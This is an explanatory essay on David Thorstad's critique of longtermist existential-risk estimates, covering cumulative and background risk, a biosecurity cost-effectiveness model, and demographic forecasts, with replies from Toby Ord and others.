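# David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk": the argument and the replies

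## The longtermist estimates and Thorstad's challenge to them

David Thorstad is a philosopher who writes about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism goes further and says that the far future usually matters most in deciding what to do. Both views are held mainly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many longtermists' top priority is reducing existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as the risk of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Thorstad thinks the leading estimates of the value of this work are too high, often by many orders of magnitude. He gives his reasons in a series of five blog posts and in a paper, which first appeared as Thorstad (2023), *Three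 mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

### The case for reducing extinction risk

The longtermist argument starts from the premises that a good life counts for as much in fifty thousand years as it does now, and that a world with more good lives in it is better. On these premises, the loss from human extinction includes the lives of everyone who would have come later, as well as those of everyone alive. Nobody knows how many future people there would be, but the number could be very large. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10^52 as an example.

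No action can guarantee humanity's survival, so longtermists compare actions by their expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives. If enough lives are at stake, even a very small chance of saving them can have a large expected value. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew states the longtermist argument fairly in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, though he rejects its conclusion. The argument is that, for a fixed amount of resources, the longtermist's favoured projects have greater expected value than any alternative, including projects for the health and well-being of people now alive.

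In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that humanity never leaves Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He then considered an action that lowers existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is a reduction in probability of 10^-8. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^-8 gives 10^8, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom wrote that this reduction is worth at least "a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

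For comparison, Thorstad cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving a hundred million people would cost $500 billion. Even if Bostrom overstated the number of future lives a thousandfold, the same reduction in risk would still be worth 100,000 lives. He called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run as software, either of which could make the total far larger.

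Bostrom's action is imaginary, but in 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend strong longtermism, applied the same kind of reasoning to real efforts to detect dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s. They estimated that these early efforts had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. Their figure for GiveWell's top charities, which the forum post *A case against strong longtermism* repeats, is 0.025 lives per $100, or $4,000 per life. On these estimates, looking for asteroids was more than 28,000 times as cost-effective.

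A gap that wide can outweigh most differences of moral opinion. Someone might believe that we owe more to people alive today, or that we should be wary of long shots, and still find it hard to reject an intervention that costs fourteen cents per life. Thorstad agrees, writing in the first blog post that if the estimates are right, the truth of longtermism is nearly a foregone conclusion on many philosophical views.

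### Measuring risk

Everything now depends on what it means to reduce existential risk by some amount, and people use the phrase in several ways.

Per-century risk is the chance of extinction within one century, given that humanity has survived until then. (Thorstad calls it period risk in the paper and per-unit risk on the blog.) Cumulative risk is the chance that extinction happens at least once over a whole stretch of time. If per-century risk is r and stays the same for N centuries, then

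cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The term (1 − r)^N is the chance of surviving all N centuries. If r is 20% per century, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is about 89%, compared with about 0.1% if r is 0.01%.

Reductions can also be relative or absolute. A relative reduction takes away a fraction of the risk there is, so a relative 10% cut turns a 20% risk into 18%. An absolute reduction subtracts percentage points, so an absolute 10% cut turns the same 20% into 10%. (The blog post mistakenly gives 18% for both, a slip that a reader caught in the comments.)

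Bostrom's multiplication works only for an absolute reduction in risk. For a relative reduction, he would also have to multiply by the starting risk. If that were 20%, a relative cut of 10^-8 would be worth twenty million lives instead of a hundred million. Thorstad treats this as a minor issue because many effective altruists think the risk is high, and when it is, choosing a relative rather than an absolute reduction changes the answer by a factor of ten or less.

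Thorstad puts much more weight on the fact that Bostrom's reduction must be a reduction in cumulative risk. Crediting an action with 10^-8 of all 10^16 lives assumes that it adds 10^-8 to the chance of surviving all of the next ten million centuries. For that to happen, per-century risk must fall much further than the small number suggests.

Many longtermists put the existential risk in this century at around 15 to 20%. If risk stayed at that level, humanity would probably be gone within a thousand years, leaving no vast future to protect. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if they accept the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad examined the hypothesis in an earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.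 He argued that a pessimistic view of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing that risk. The later paper mostly sets the hypothesis aside, although much of his critics' reply depends on it.

### What Thorstad grants

Philosophers can resist the longtermist conclusion in many ways without disputing the numerical estimates. Some hold that creating additional happy people does not make the world better, which removes most of the value of a large future. Pettigrew grants longtermists their theory of value but argues that we should use a risk-sensitive decision theory that gives more weight to worse outcomes. Others discount the well-being of future people, or think that present duties, such as repairing past injustice, come first.

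Thorstad uses none of these objections. He works with a broadly total view of population value, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, and a broadly consequentialist approach, which judges actions by how good their results are. He does this partly because philosophers often think these assumptions are the most favourable to people who want to reduce existential risk. It also keeps his argument separate from the other objections, so that readers can combine it with them. He thinks this matters because, although neutrality about creating people may hold up against even astronomical numbers, many of the other objections would be more persuasive if the numbers were lower.

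These concessions are also close to what he believes. Thorstad (2023), in *Blog update*, describes himself as accepting or sympathetic to consequentialism, the total view, expected value maximisation and "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain but modest one. In a second post, Thorstad (2024), *Blog update*, he recalls that when he arrived in Oxford in 2020, people widely thought that someone with these views would almost inevitably become a longtermist. His research on the subject has mainly aimed to show that such a person might not.

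The dispute is mostly an empirical one about how long humanity is likely to last and how many people there will be, so a longtermist cannot dismiss Thorstad as someone who cares less about future people.

His other large assumption is that the catastrophe is extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes disasters that people survive but never recover from, such as a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Thorstad leaves these out because many of the estimates he examines do the same, and he does not want to be accused of manipulating the assumptions. He adds that including them would make the models much more complicated and might not change the results much, since on many views little value would remain after such a disaster. He invites readers to apply his conclusions only to extinction, and to say something different about existential risk more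 broadly, if they wish. Someone who mainly worries about a permanent dictatorship, for example, could accept all of his arithmetic and still want a separate calculation.

### The three mistakes and the history of the paper

Thorstad finds three mistakes in the leading estimates, many of which make more than one of them:

- Longtermists count reductions in cumulative risk over the whole future, although people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few nearby ones.
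- They ignore background risk, meaning the extinction risks that a given project leaves unchanged, any of which could still end the future that the project was supposed to save.
- They neglect population dynamics, treating a region's carrying capacity (the largest population that its resources could support) as if it were a forecast of how many people will live there.

"Mistake" is a strong word for some of what Thorstad criticizes. He objects that Bostrom's claim misleads by making a very large change look tiny, but he does not accuse Bostrom of multiplying wrongly and says outright that the claim is not, strictly speaking, false. More generally, he thinks longtermists have left out quantities that could change the answer by orders of magnitude, and that philosophers have therefore spent their time arguing about the wrong things.

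The argument grew out of Thorstad's work on the time of perils. One post in an earlier blog series had pointed out that the 2022 paper could also be read as exposing the error of ignoring background risk when valuing risk reduction. In May 2023 Thorstad announced a follow-up that would develop this point and add two more. He was then a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and about to move to Vanderbilt University.

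Thorstad published the first post of the new series on 27 May 2023. That July, a user shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site (Eevee and Thorstad 2023, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). Links from that time still carry the blog's original name, Ineffective Altruism. Thorstad had already changed the name to Reflective Altruism by mid-May, after finding the old one "hit much harder" than he had intended, but he did not finish moving the site to a new address until 2024.

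The institute published the working paper in July 2023. On the blog, the first three posts each cover one mistake, and the fourth covers what happens under more optimistic assumptions about population. The fifth, from 3 November 2023, discusses the implications. David Mathers, a forum commenter who is less sceptical than Thorstad, cites that post for the suggestion that if people keep finding ways the estimates could be wildly wrong, they should at some point stop trusting them.

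The journal *Ethics* then published the paper in 2024 (volume 135, issue 1, pages 122 to 150), according to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. The title lost its first word and became "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk". The abstract is also shorter, giving only the number of mistakes and lessons, whereas in the working paper's abstract Thorstad named each mistake and stated four lessons for the study of existential risk.

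A change to the introduction matters more, and Thorstad has explained how it came about. The draft that he submitted said that under many assumptions, once one corrects the mistakes, "the value of existential risk mitigation will be far from astronomical". The July working paper has the same sentence. A referee complained that this was too weak, because in the referee's view the only assumptions worth considering were ones that make the value extremely small. Thorstad rewrote the sentence to say that under many assumptions "short-termist interventions will be more valuable than long-termist interventions", even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed. (Short-termist interventions are those that help people in the near term, such as bed nets.)

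He told this story on the forum to explain why his papers do not remind readers that a claim he doubts might still be true. He said that almost all of his academic readers are less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticises, and that when journals reject his papers on effective altruism, the most common reason is that a referee or editor thinks those claims are too poor to deserve a reply.

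The new sentence commits Thorstad to more than the old one did. The draft allowed that a project could be far from astronomically valuable and still do ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets. The published version makes a claim about which of the two does more good per dollar, and readers can check it against the longtermists' own models. Thorstad uses a short-termist benchmark of about $100 per year of life saved, his rough figure for the best present-day health charities.

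## Risk over time: cumulative risk and background risk

### How far risk would have to fall

Bostrom's action adds 10^-8 to the chance that humanity survives another billion years, or ten million centuries. Afterwards, that chance must be at least 10^-8. At a constant risk of r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N, so the highest constant risk that fits Bostrom's action solves

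(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

The answer is about 1.8 × 10^-6, or slightly under two in a million, per century. (Thorstad's working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, a small error that doesn't affect the argument.) For someone who puts today's risk at 20% per century, risk would therefore have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low for ten million centuries.

Suppose instead that Bostrom's action lowers risk in this century only. His population of one billion gives 10^9 hundred-year lives per century. If humanity survives this century and risk then stays at r per century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is therefore worth 10^-8 × 10^9 / r lives. That is 50 lives if risk is 20% per century, and a hundred million, Bostrom's own figure, if risk is one in ten million per century. The results differ only because of the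 risk assumed for later centuries.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, made much the same point in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on Thorstad's paper. He accepts that surviving for a billion years requires an average risk of about one in a billion per year, and doubts that Bostrom would disagree. But he says the action itself only has to get humanity through the present danger, provided there is some chance that risk later falls that far for other reasons. Ord thinks such low risk is possible, citing the nautilus family, which has lasted about 500 million years. He suggests that a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that level would be enough for Bostrom's estimate to work, and his own best guess of that chance is much higher.

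Ord is right about what the action has to cause, but one in a million is too generous to Bostrom. If the chance of reaching safety is only one in a million, the expected value of the action falls from a hundred million lives to about a hundred, unless the safe future has far more people than Bostrom's conservative scenario. The nautilus is also weak evidence about humans. It shows that a family of animals can survive natural hazards for a very long time, but longtermists who put this century's risk at 15 to 20% are mostly worried about technology.

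Dan Keys, commenting on Eevee and Thorstad's forum copy of the first blog post, gave a two-stage example. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving for a billion, and that people today can affect only the 1%. To add 10^-8 to the chance of lasting a billion years, they have to raise the 1% to 1.01%. If the risk is the same in each of the ten centuries, it is about 36.9% per century, and cutting this century's risk to 36.3% would be enough.

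That is a much smaller task than cutting risk by a factor of 100,000, but it is still a far larger change than Bostrom's wording suggests. The chance of surviving the next thousand years must rise by 10^-4, which is ten thousand times his 10^-8.

Thorstad replied that Keys's starting point is already a fairly strong claim about risk per century. He agreed that a constant rate is a poor summary when risk varies a lot between centuries, and said he had used one partly because it was simpler. His main objection was that Keys had assigned probabilities without defending them and, as he put it, "assignments of probability are not arguments". If technology drives risk, and technology is advancing quickly, then someone who expects risk to fall needs to explain why.

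### The biosecurity estimate

Bostrom's example is a thought experiment, so Thorstad also tests his corrections on an estimate with a budget attached. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether it is worth spending money to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity. They calculated

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme. They put it at $250 billion, which would bring human and animal health systems around the world up to minimum international standards and keep them there. N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes they expect in a century, and L is the number of life-years each would destroy. For L, they assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for one to two million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. This gives roughly 10^16 life-years.

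R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. The World Bank had estimated that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a reduction of only 1% for extinction-level threats, since anyone designing such a pathogen would probably try to defeat medical defences.

N is the hardest number to estimate, and they tried three ways of doing it:

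- Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave median estimates of 0.05% for extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and 2% for extinction from an engineered one. This gives a range of 0.0005 to 0.02.
- Risk assessments of laboratory work on dangerous influenza strains give a yearly chance of a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The result is 1.6 × 10^-6 to 8 × 10^-5 per century.
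- In records of terrorism and war, attacks become rarer at a steady rate as death tolls grow. Extending that pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those lead to extinction, gives 5 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4 per century.

With the highest survey figure, the programme saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^12 life-years in expectation, at 12.5 cents each. Across all three methods, the cost per life-year ranges from 12.5 cents to $1,600. Governments in rich countries often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of healthy life, so the programme looks cheap by comparison.

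### Adding the other risks

Thorstad keeps these inputs and adds the risk of extinction from other causes. He splits the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a non-biological part n, so that r = b + n. The programme lowers b by 1% and leaves n unchanged. If something else ends humanity two centuries later, preventing the pandemic adds two centuries of human survival rather than a million years.

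Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. Thorstad counts a century's life-years only if humanity reaches the end of it, so the expected future is

10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + ...] = 10^12 × (1 − r)/r

Thorstad stops the sum after ten thousand centuries, but at the levels of risk he considers, the later terms are too small to matter. If the programme cuts biological risk in every century, total risk falls from r to r − 0.01b. Subtracting the old future from the new one gives the life-years gained:

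10^12 × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10^12 × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

If the programme cuts biological risk in this century only, it adds 0.01b to the chance of getting through the century. People who get through can expect 1/r centuries, so the gain is

10^12 × 0.01b / r

Dividing $250 billion by these gains gives the costs below, in dollars per life-year. The short-termist benchmark is about $100.

| Source of the biological risk estimate | Original estimate | Cut in every century, r = 20% | Cut in every century, r = 1% | Cut in this century, r = 20% | Cut in this century, r = 1% |
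|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.125 to 5 | 50 to 2,000 | 0.25 to 5 | 250 to 10,000 | 25 to 500 |
| Laboratory research | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 31 to 1,600 | 62,500 to 3.1 million | 3,100 to 156,000 |
| Terrorism and war | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 18 to 50 | 36,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

The survey row differs from the one in Thorstad's working paper, which contains two slips. He copied the lowest survey estimate as 0.005, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005. Their $5.00 matches 0.0005, while 0.005 would give 50 cents. The mistake makes his upper costs for this row ten times too low in all four revised columns. (At 1% risk with a cut in this century, for example, he has $50 where the formula gives $500.)

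He also gives $13 as the lowest cost when total risk is 1% and the cut is to risk in this century. That figure uses a biological risk of 2%, which cannot be part of a total risk of 1%. His own footnote caps biological risk at 1%, and with that value the formula gives $25. Both slips make biosecurity look cheaper than his model implies, so correcting them slightly helps his case.

The formula for a cut in risk this century depends on b/r, the share of total risk that is biological. Dividing $250 billion by the life-years gained gives a cost per life-year of $25 divided by that share. The minimum is therefore $25, when all the risk is biological, and the cost rises to $250 if only a tenth of it is. At constant risk, this programme beats the $100 benchmark only if biology accounts for more than a quarter of the total.

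The paper's benchmark, a 2021 GiveWell estimate of $5,000 to save a life with bed nets, is still close to current estimates. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives $5,500 for nets and a range of $3,500 to $5,500 across its four recommended programmes, which is $70 to $110 per life-year at fifty years per life. Thorstad leaves out any long-term benefits of saving those lives, such as economic growth, and he considers this a large concession to the other side.

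### What the $250 billion buys

Thorstad presents a cut to risk in every century as part of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original model, to which he adds only background risk. He says they ask how valuable it would be to cut biological risk by 1% across all time periods, and he treats limiting the cut to this century as a further correction. But they write that $250 billion would buy "1 century's worth of global protection", and their N counts catastrophes in a single century. On his blog, Thorstad himself describes R as a reduction in this century only.

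So they did not assume that one payment would lower risk for a million years, and the columns for a cut in every century do not describe their programme. The columns that do describe it show higher costs, so this doesn't help their estimate.

They assumed that if humanity escapes a biological catastrophe this century, it will go on to live 10^16 life-years. The one-century formula gives exactly the same total if r = 10^-4 and the sum has no time limit. This value of r is a risk of one in ten thousand per century, which is the risk faced by a species that lasts a million years on average. The gain is then 10^12 × 0.01b / 10^-4 = 10^14 × b life-years, which reproduces every cost in the original column.

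Apart from b itself, that calculation depends only on the risk after this century. This century could be very dangerous, and surviving it would still be worth a million years if later centuries were safe. Thorstad gets his higher costs by assuming that a risk of 20% or 1% continues indefinitely.

Ord says he cannot see how ignoring background risk differs much from the mistake about cumulative risk. He agrees that if risk stays high, the value of preventing a catastrophe now falls "from 'overwhelming' to just 'large'". But he thinks it is reasonable to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk stays high. He adds that a million years would be an underestimate if humanity had even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, because a 1-in-400 chance of 500 million years adds 1.25 million years to the expected lifespan. Another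 commenter asks why persistent high risk is the more contentious assumption, and calls this the heart of the disagreement.

The survey estimate of a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic this century is two hundred times the total risk that a typical species faces in a century. Anyone who combines it with a million-year future is assuming that risk will fall at least two-hundredfold. The other two methods give biological risks of around one in ten thousand or less, so they don't require such a fall, although the 15 to 20% total risk that many longtermists accept still does. Thorstad's constant 20% is also a strong assumption, because the longtermists he quotes were estimating risk in this century, and few of them expect it to stay at that level forever.

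Even "large" may overstate the value of this programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with the value of future life-years discounted, so that distant generations hardly counted. At a 1% discount rate, the survey estimate gave $770 to $30,000 per life-year, which is competitive with health spending in rich countries but not with bed nets. The other methods gave more than $100,000. But they thought there were probably far cheaper ways to reduce extinction risk than upgrading every health system in the world. We can infer little from their figures, or from Thorstad's corrections to them, about the cost-effectiveness of a small project aimed only at the worst pathogens.

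Ord was more interested in an objection that Thorstad put in a footnote. The model estimates the average number of catastrophes and the average size of the future separately, then multiplies them. But a world with more catastrophes probably has a shorter future, so multiplying the averages overstates the expected loss. Ord wrote that he would have loved to see this objection developed.

### Why high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

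Thorstad thinks the common argument that existential risk deserves attention because it is so high can backfire. In the one-century formula, raising the non-biological risk makes r larger while b stays the same, so the value of biosecurity falls. If you become convinced that nuclear war is more likely than you thought, you therefore have a reason to expect less value from preventing an engineered pandemic, and vice versa.

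The general result comes from *High risk, low reward*, the version of Thorstad's 2022 paper accepted by *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. It starts from what he calls the Simple Model, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and people today can affect only their own century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

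In this model, a relative cut of a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk r. Halving a 20% risk lowers the chance of extinction by more than halving a 2% risk does, but the expected future is shorter when risk is higher, and the two effects cancel exactly. An absolute cut of size f lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount at any level of risk, so only the shorter future matters. Its value is f × v / r, so removing one percentage point is a hundred times as valuable when risk is 1% as when it is 100%.

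More optimistic assumptions about the future do not remove the problem. If value grows linearly from century to century, cutting this century's risk by a relative 10% is worth half a present-day century when the risk per century is 20%, and fifty present-day centuries when it is 0.2%. If value stays constant and risk starts at 20%, even a 10% cut in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

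Thorstad concludes that many people in these debates "may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents". He allows that lower risk might be harder to reduce, which would count against this conclusion. He also says the result holds "unless more is said". The obvious addition is the claim that risk will soon fall and stay low.

Ord broadly agrees, and says he had already made the point in *The Precipice*. There he noted that people who think risk is low usually take this as a reason not to work on it, even though low risk per century can make the work more valuable. He was surprised that Thorstad cited the book in this part of the paper only for endorsing the time of perils. His complaint seems fair, since Thorstad's result extends a model that came from Ord.

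### Cooperation across generations

If most of the value depends on risk staying low, later generations have to keep it low. Thorstad thinks this will be difficult. Safety may require large sacrifices, but each generation suffers only a tiny part of the loss from extinction, because most of the people who would lose out have not been born. People also tend to be impatient and only partly altruistic, and a generation that does its share cannot monitor later ones or punish them for doing less.

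He illustrates the scale by supposing that the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and that the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. A hundred thousand later generations would then have to run no risk to bring the average down to the target.

The average is a poor guide here, as Thorstad's answer to Keys suggests. If humanity survives a century with a 10% risk, the danger from that century is over, and later generations don't have to make up for it. A recurring risk, however, would ruin the long-term future. Thorstad's worry about enforcement still applies, since each new generation could let risk rise.

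Ord thought this was a very good part of the paper. He said that many people, including some who campaign on existential risk, neglect the need to keep risk low once it has fallen. One of his proposals is a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. If the risk were 10% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about an 81% chance of never going extinct. If the risk stayed constant, even at 0.01% per century, the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

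A constitution would not enforce itself, however, and Thorstad asks whether people today may bind later generations who had no say in the agreement.

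## Future population: demographic forecasts against carrying capacity

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that the population stays fixed for as long as humanity lasts, at one billion people for Bostrom and ten billion for Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The third mistake Thorstad identifies concerns this assumption.

### From carrying capacity to future lives

Longtermists usually estimate the number of future lives by multiplying the number a region could support in a century by the number of centuries people could live there. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws one stick figure for every ten billion people. If ten billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another 500 million years, and each lived for a hundred years, he would need five million more figures, enough to fill 20,000 pages. Greaves and MacAskill extend the method to the solar system and the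 Milky Way.

Thorstad recalculates these totals with a constant risk of extinction, which limits how many centuries people can expect to last.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Total lives | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10^10 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
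| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

A 20% risk leaves only 4 to 40 billion future lives on Earth. The totals for space settlement stay enormous even at that risk. The solar system total is 4 × 10^19 lives, hundreds of times more than the largest Earth-bound total before any correction.

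But Thorstad gets these space totals by generously assuming that the whole region is full from the start. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and at 20% risk per century the chance of surviving that long is about 10^-97. At 0.1% risk per century, the chance is 37%. A galaxy full of people is therefore realistic only if risk is already low or soon will be.

### What demographers expect

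Demographers try to predict how many children people will have, rather than starting from carrying capacity. For most of history, the population stayed close to carrying capacity. When the food supply grew, so did the population, until most people were again close to subsistence. Industrialisation ended this Malthusian pattern, and richer people chose to have smaller families. Global fertility has fallen from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3.

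In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) asked what would happen if fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. They followed the United Nations' central projection to 2100, then let every country move to that rate over a few decades. Their model tracks the people born in each year as they age, have children and die. It gives fewer than 30 billion future births, compared with about 120 billion so far. MacAskill's illustration would then need three stick figures to represent future people, instead of five million. Annual births would fall from 140 million to 20 million by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century.

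A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. A population needs about 2.05 births per woman to replace itself, so at 1.66 each generation is 81% as large as the one before. At 140 million births a year, a thirty-year generation has 4.2 billion people, and the total is

4.2 billion × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + ...) = 4.2 billion / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 22 billion

The full model gives a higher figure because fertility takes decades to fall that far.

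The exact fertility rate has little effect on the number of future births while it stays well below two. Geruso and Spears's percentages imply about 20 billion future births at a rate of 1.0 and about 35 billion at 1.8. The rate matters much more close to replacement, where the rough formula gives about 170 billion births at 2.0 and a total that would grow until extinction at 2.05.

If there are 25 billion future lives, Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in risk is worth 250 lives instead of a hundred million. At the highest survey estimate of the risk, the biosecurity programme costs about $625 per life-year, counting only people not yet born and assuming each lives eighty years. That is well above the $100 benchmark, even with no background risk.

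The published version of the chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, keeps the estimate of fewer than 30 billion. It appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Thorstad edited with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett.

More recent forecasts are mostly similar. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest official projections, gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. UN demographers expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to be 10.2 billion in 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. They expect a fertility rate of 1.84 by 2100, and Swanson and Tayman (2025) point out that the population would eventually fall to zero if the rate stayed there.

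The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the decline will start much sooner. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they believe the world probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026, and that they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056.

Few population projections go beyond 2100. One that does comes from Samir KC at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. His central scenario has 4.2 billion people in 2300, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). Across his four scenarios, the total ranges from about one billion to more than 15 billion. The top of that range exceeds the ten billion that MacAskill assumes, so demographers have not ruled out that figure, at least for the next three centuries.

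### Whether fertility will recover

Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with good records in which the average number of children per woman over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9, and in none of them has it since risen above two. They also cite a statistical forecast that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. This is good evidence about the next few generations but much weaker evidence about the next million years, because these countries have had low fertility for a few decades at most and share many of the same social changes.

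Geruso and Spears agree that following the projection down to the last couple would be silly. They want longtermists to worry that a small population would be easier to wipe out and might be unable to sustain a complex economy. The forecasters described in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* calculated that a fertility rate of 1.2 would shrink the population by 98% in two centuries, but they thought it plausible that people would act well before then.

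Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Mathers on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that he expects low fertility to end eventually unless someone actively prevents it. He reasoned that some groups have more children than others, and if their descendants do too, those groups will make up a growing share of humanity until average fertility rises again.

Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't keep their parents' norms about family size. Geruso and Spears report that in populations with fertility below three, differences between groups raise the average rate by only about 4%, which would raise a rate of 1.66 to 1.73. They also report one set of simulations in which a small group with consistently high fertility took around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

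Seven centuries is a very short part of the billion years the estimate covers. If a few hundred million people survive the decline, they could still have an enormous number of descendants. Thorstad's reply gives good reasons to expect a smaller population for centuries, but it doesn't show that selection for higher fertility will never reverse the trend.

Thorstad points out that fertility kept falling as washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and shorter working hours made children easier to have and raise. Geruso and Spears allow that artificial wombs and robot nannies might one day change this, but they don't think anyone should be confident that it will happen within 300 years, while there are still enough scientists and engineers to develop them.

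In his forum comment on Thorstad's paper, Ord defends carrying capacity as a simple, rough guide to future population. He says it is probably a poor one in many situations, but still better than extending today's trends for millions of years. He agrees that longtermists should add permanent population collapse to their list of scenarios, but says doing so "won't change the EV [expected value] much".

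The arithmetic supports MacAskill if future risk is low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that fertility never recovers and a 10% chance that the population returns to ten billion and stays there for his 500 million years. The expected number of future lives is then 5 × 10^15, only one order of magnitude below his original total.

Thorstad answers that someone who doubts the gloomiest forecast need not assume the population will reach carrying capacity, because many possibilities lie in between. He adds that reducing the population estimate by a few orders of magnitude still matters in combination with his other corrections.

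On Earth, though, the corrections for extinction risk and falling fertility partly overlap. At 20% risk per century, MacAskill's total is only 40 billion, so a projection of 20 to 30 billion leaves it at the same order of magnitude. At 1% risk, the total is 10^12, and falling fertility cuts it by a factor of more than thirty. Population decline therefore matters most to people who already think extinction is fairly unlikely.

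### Wars and famines

Longtermists often cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between no disaster and one that kills 99%, because only extinction removes all later generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this argument depends on the assumption that the survivors' descendants would bring the population back to the level it would have reached without the disaster. They test the assumption in three economic models of fertility.

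If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. In the Malthusian model, the population recovers to the size it would have had, because survivors have more resources each and therefore more children. But in that model, permanently adding to the supply of resources also permanently raises the population, so saving lives is no longer the only way to increase the number of future people.

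In the third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. When workers become scarce, wages rise, so parents lose more income by taking time off to raise a child. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people lowers the later population by an even larger percentage. The effect is strongest when about 35% die, which leaves the population more than 80% smaller in the long run. They treat this only as evidence that such cases could exist.

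Their most general result doesn't depend on the calibration. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all buildings and machines. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same and survivors have as many children each as they would have had without the war. The population stays at half of what it would have been, and the long-run loss is half the loss from extinction.

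Thorstad concludes that wars and famines may reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the reduction from extinction. That undermines the special status of extinction, but it doesn't make the future less valuable. Alexandrie and Eden accept that most lives lie in the far future. If they are right about recovery, saving people from a war, or even from malaria, could also have astronomical value. Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per life-year for bed nets would then greatly understate their value.

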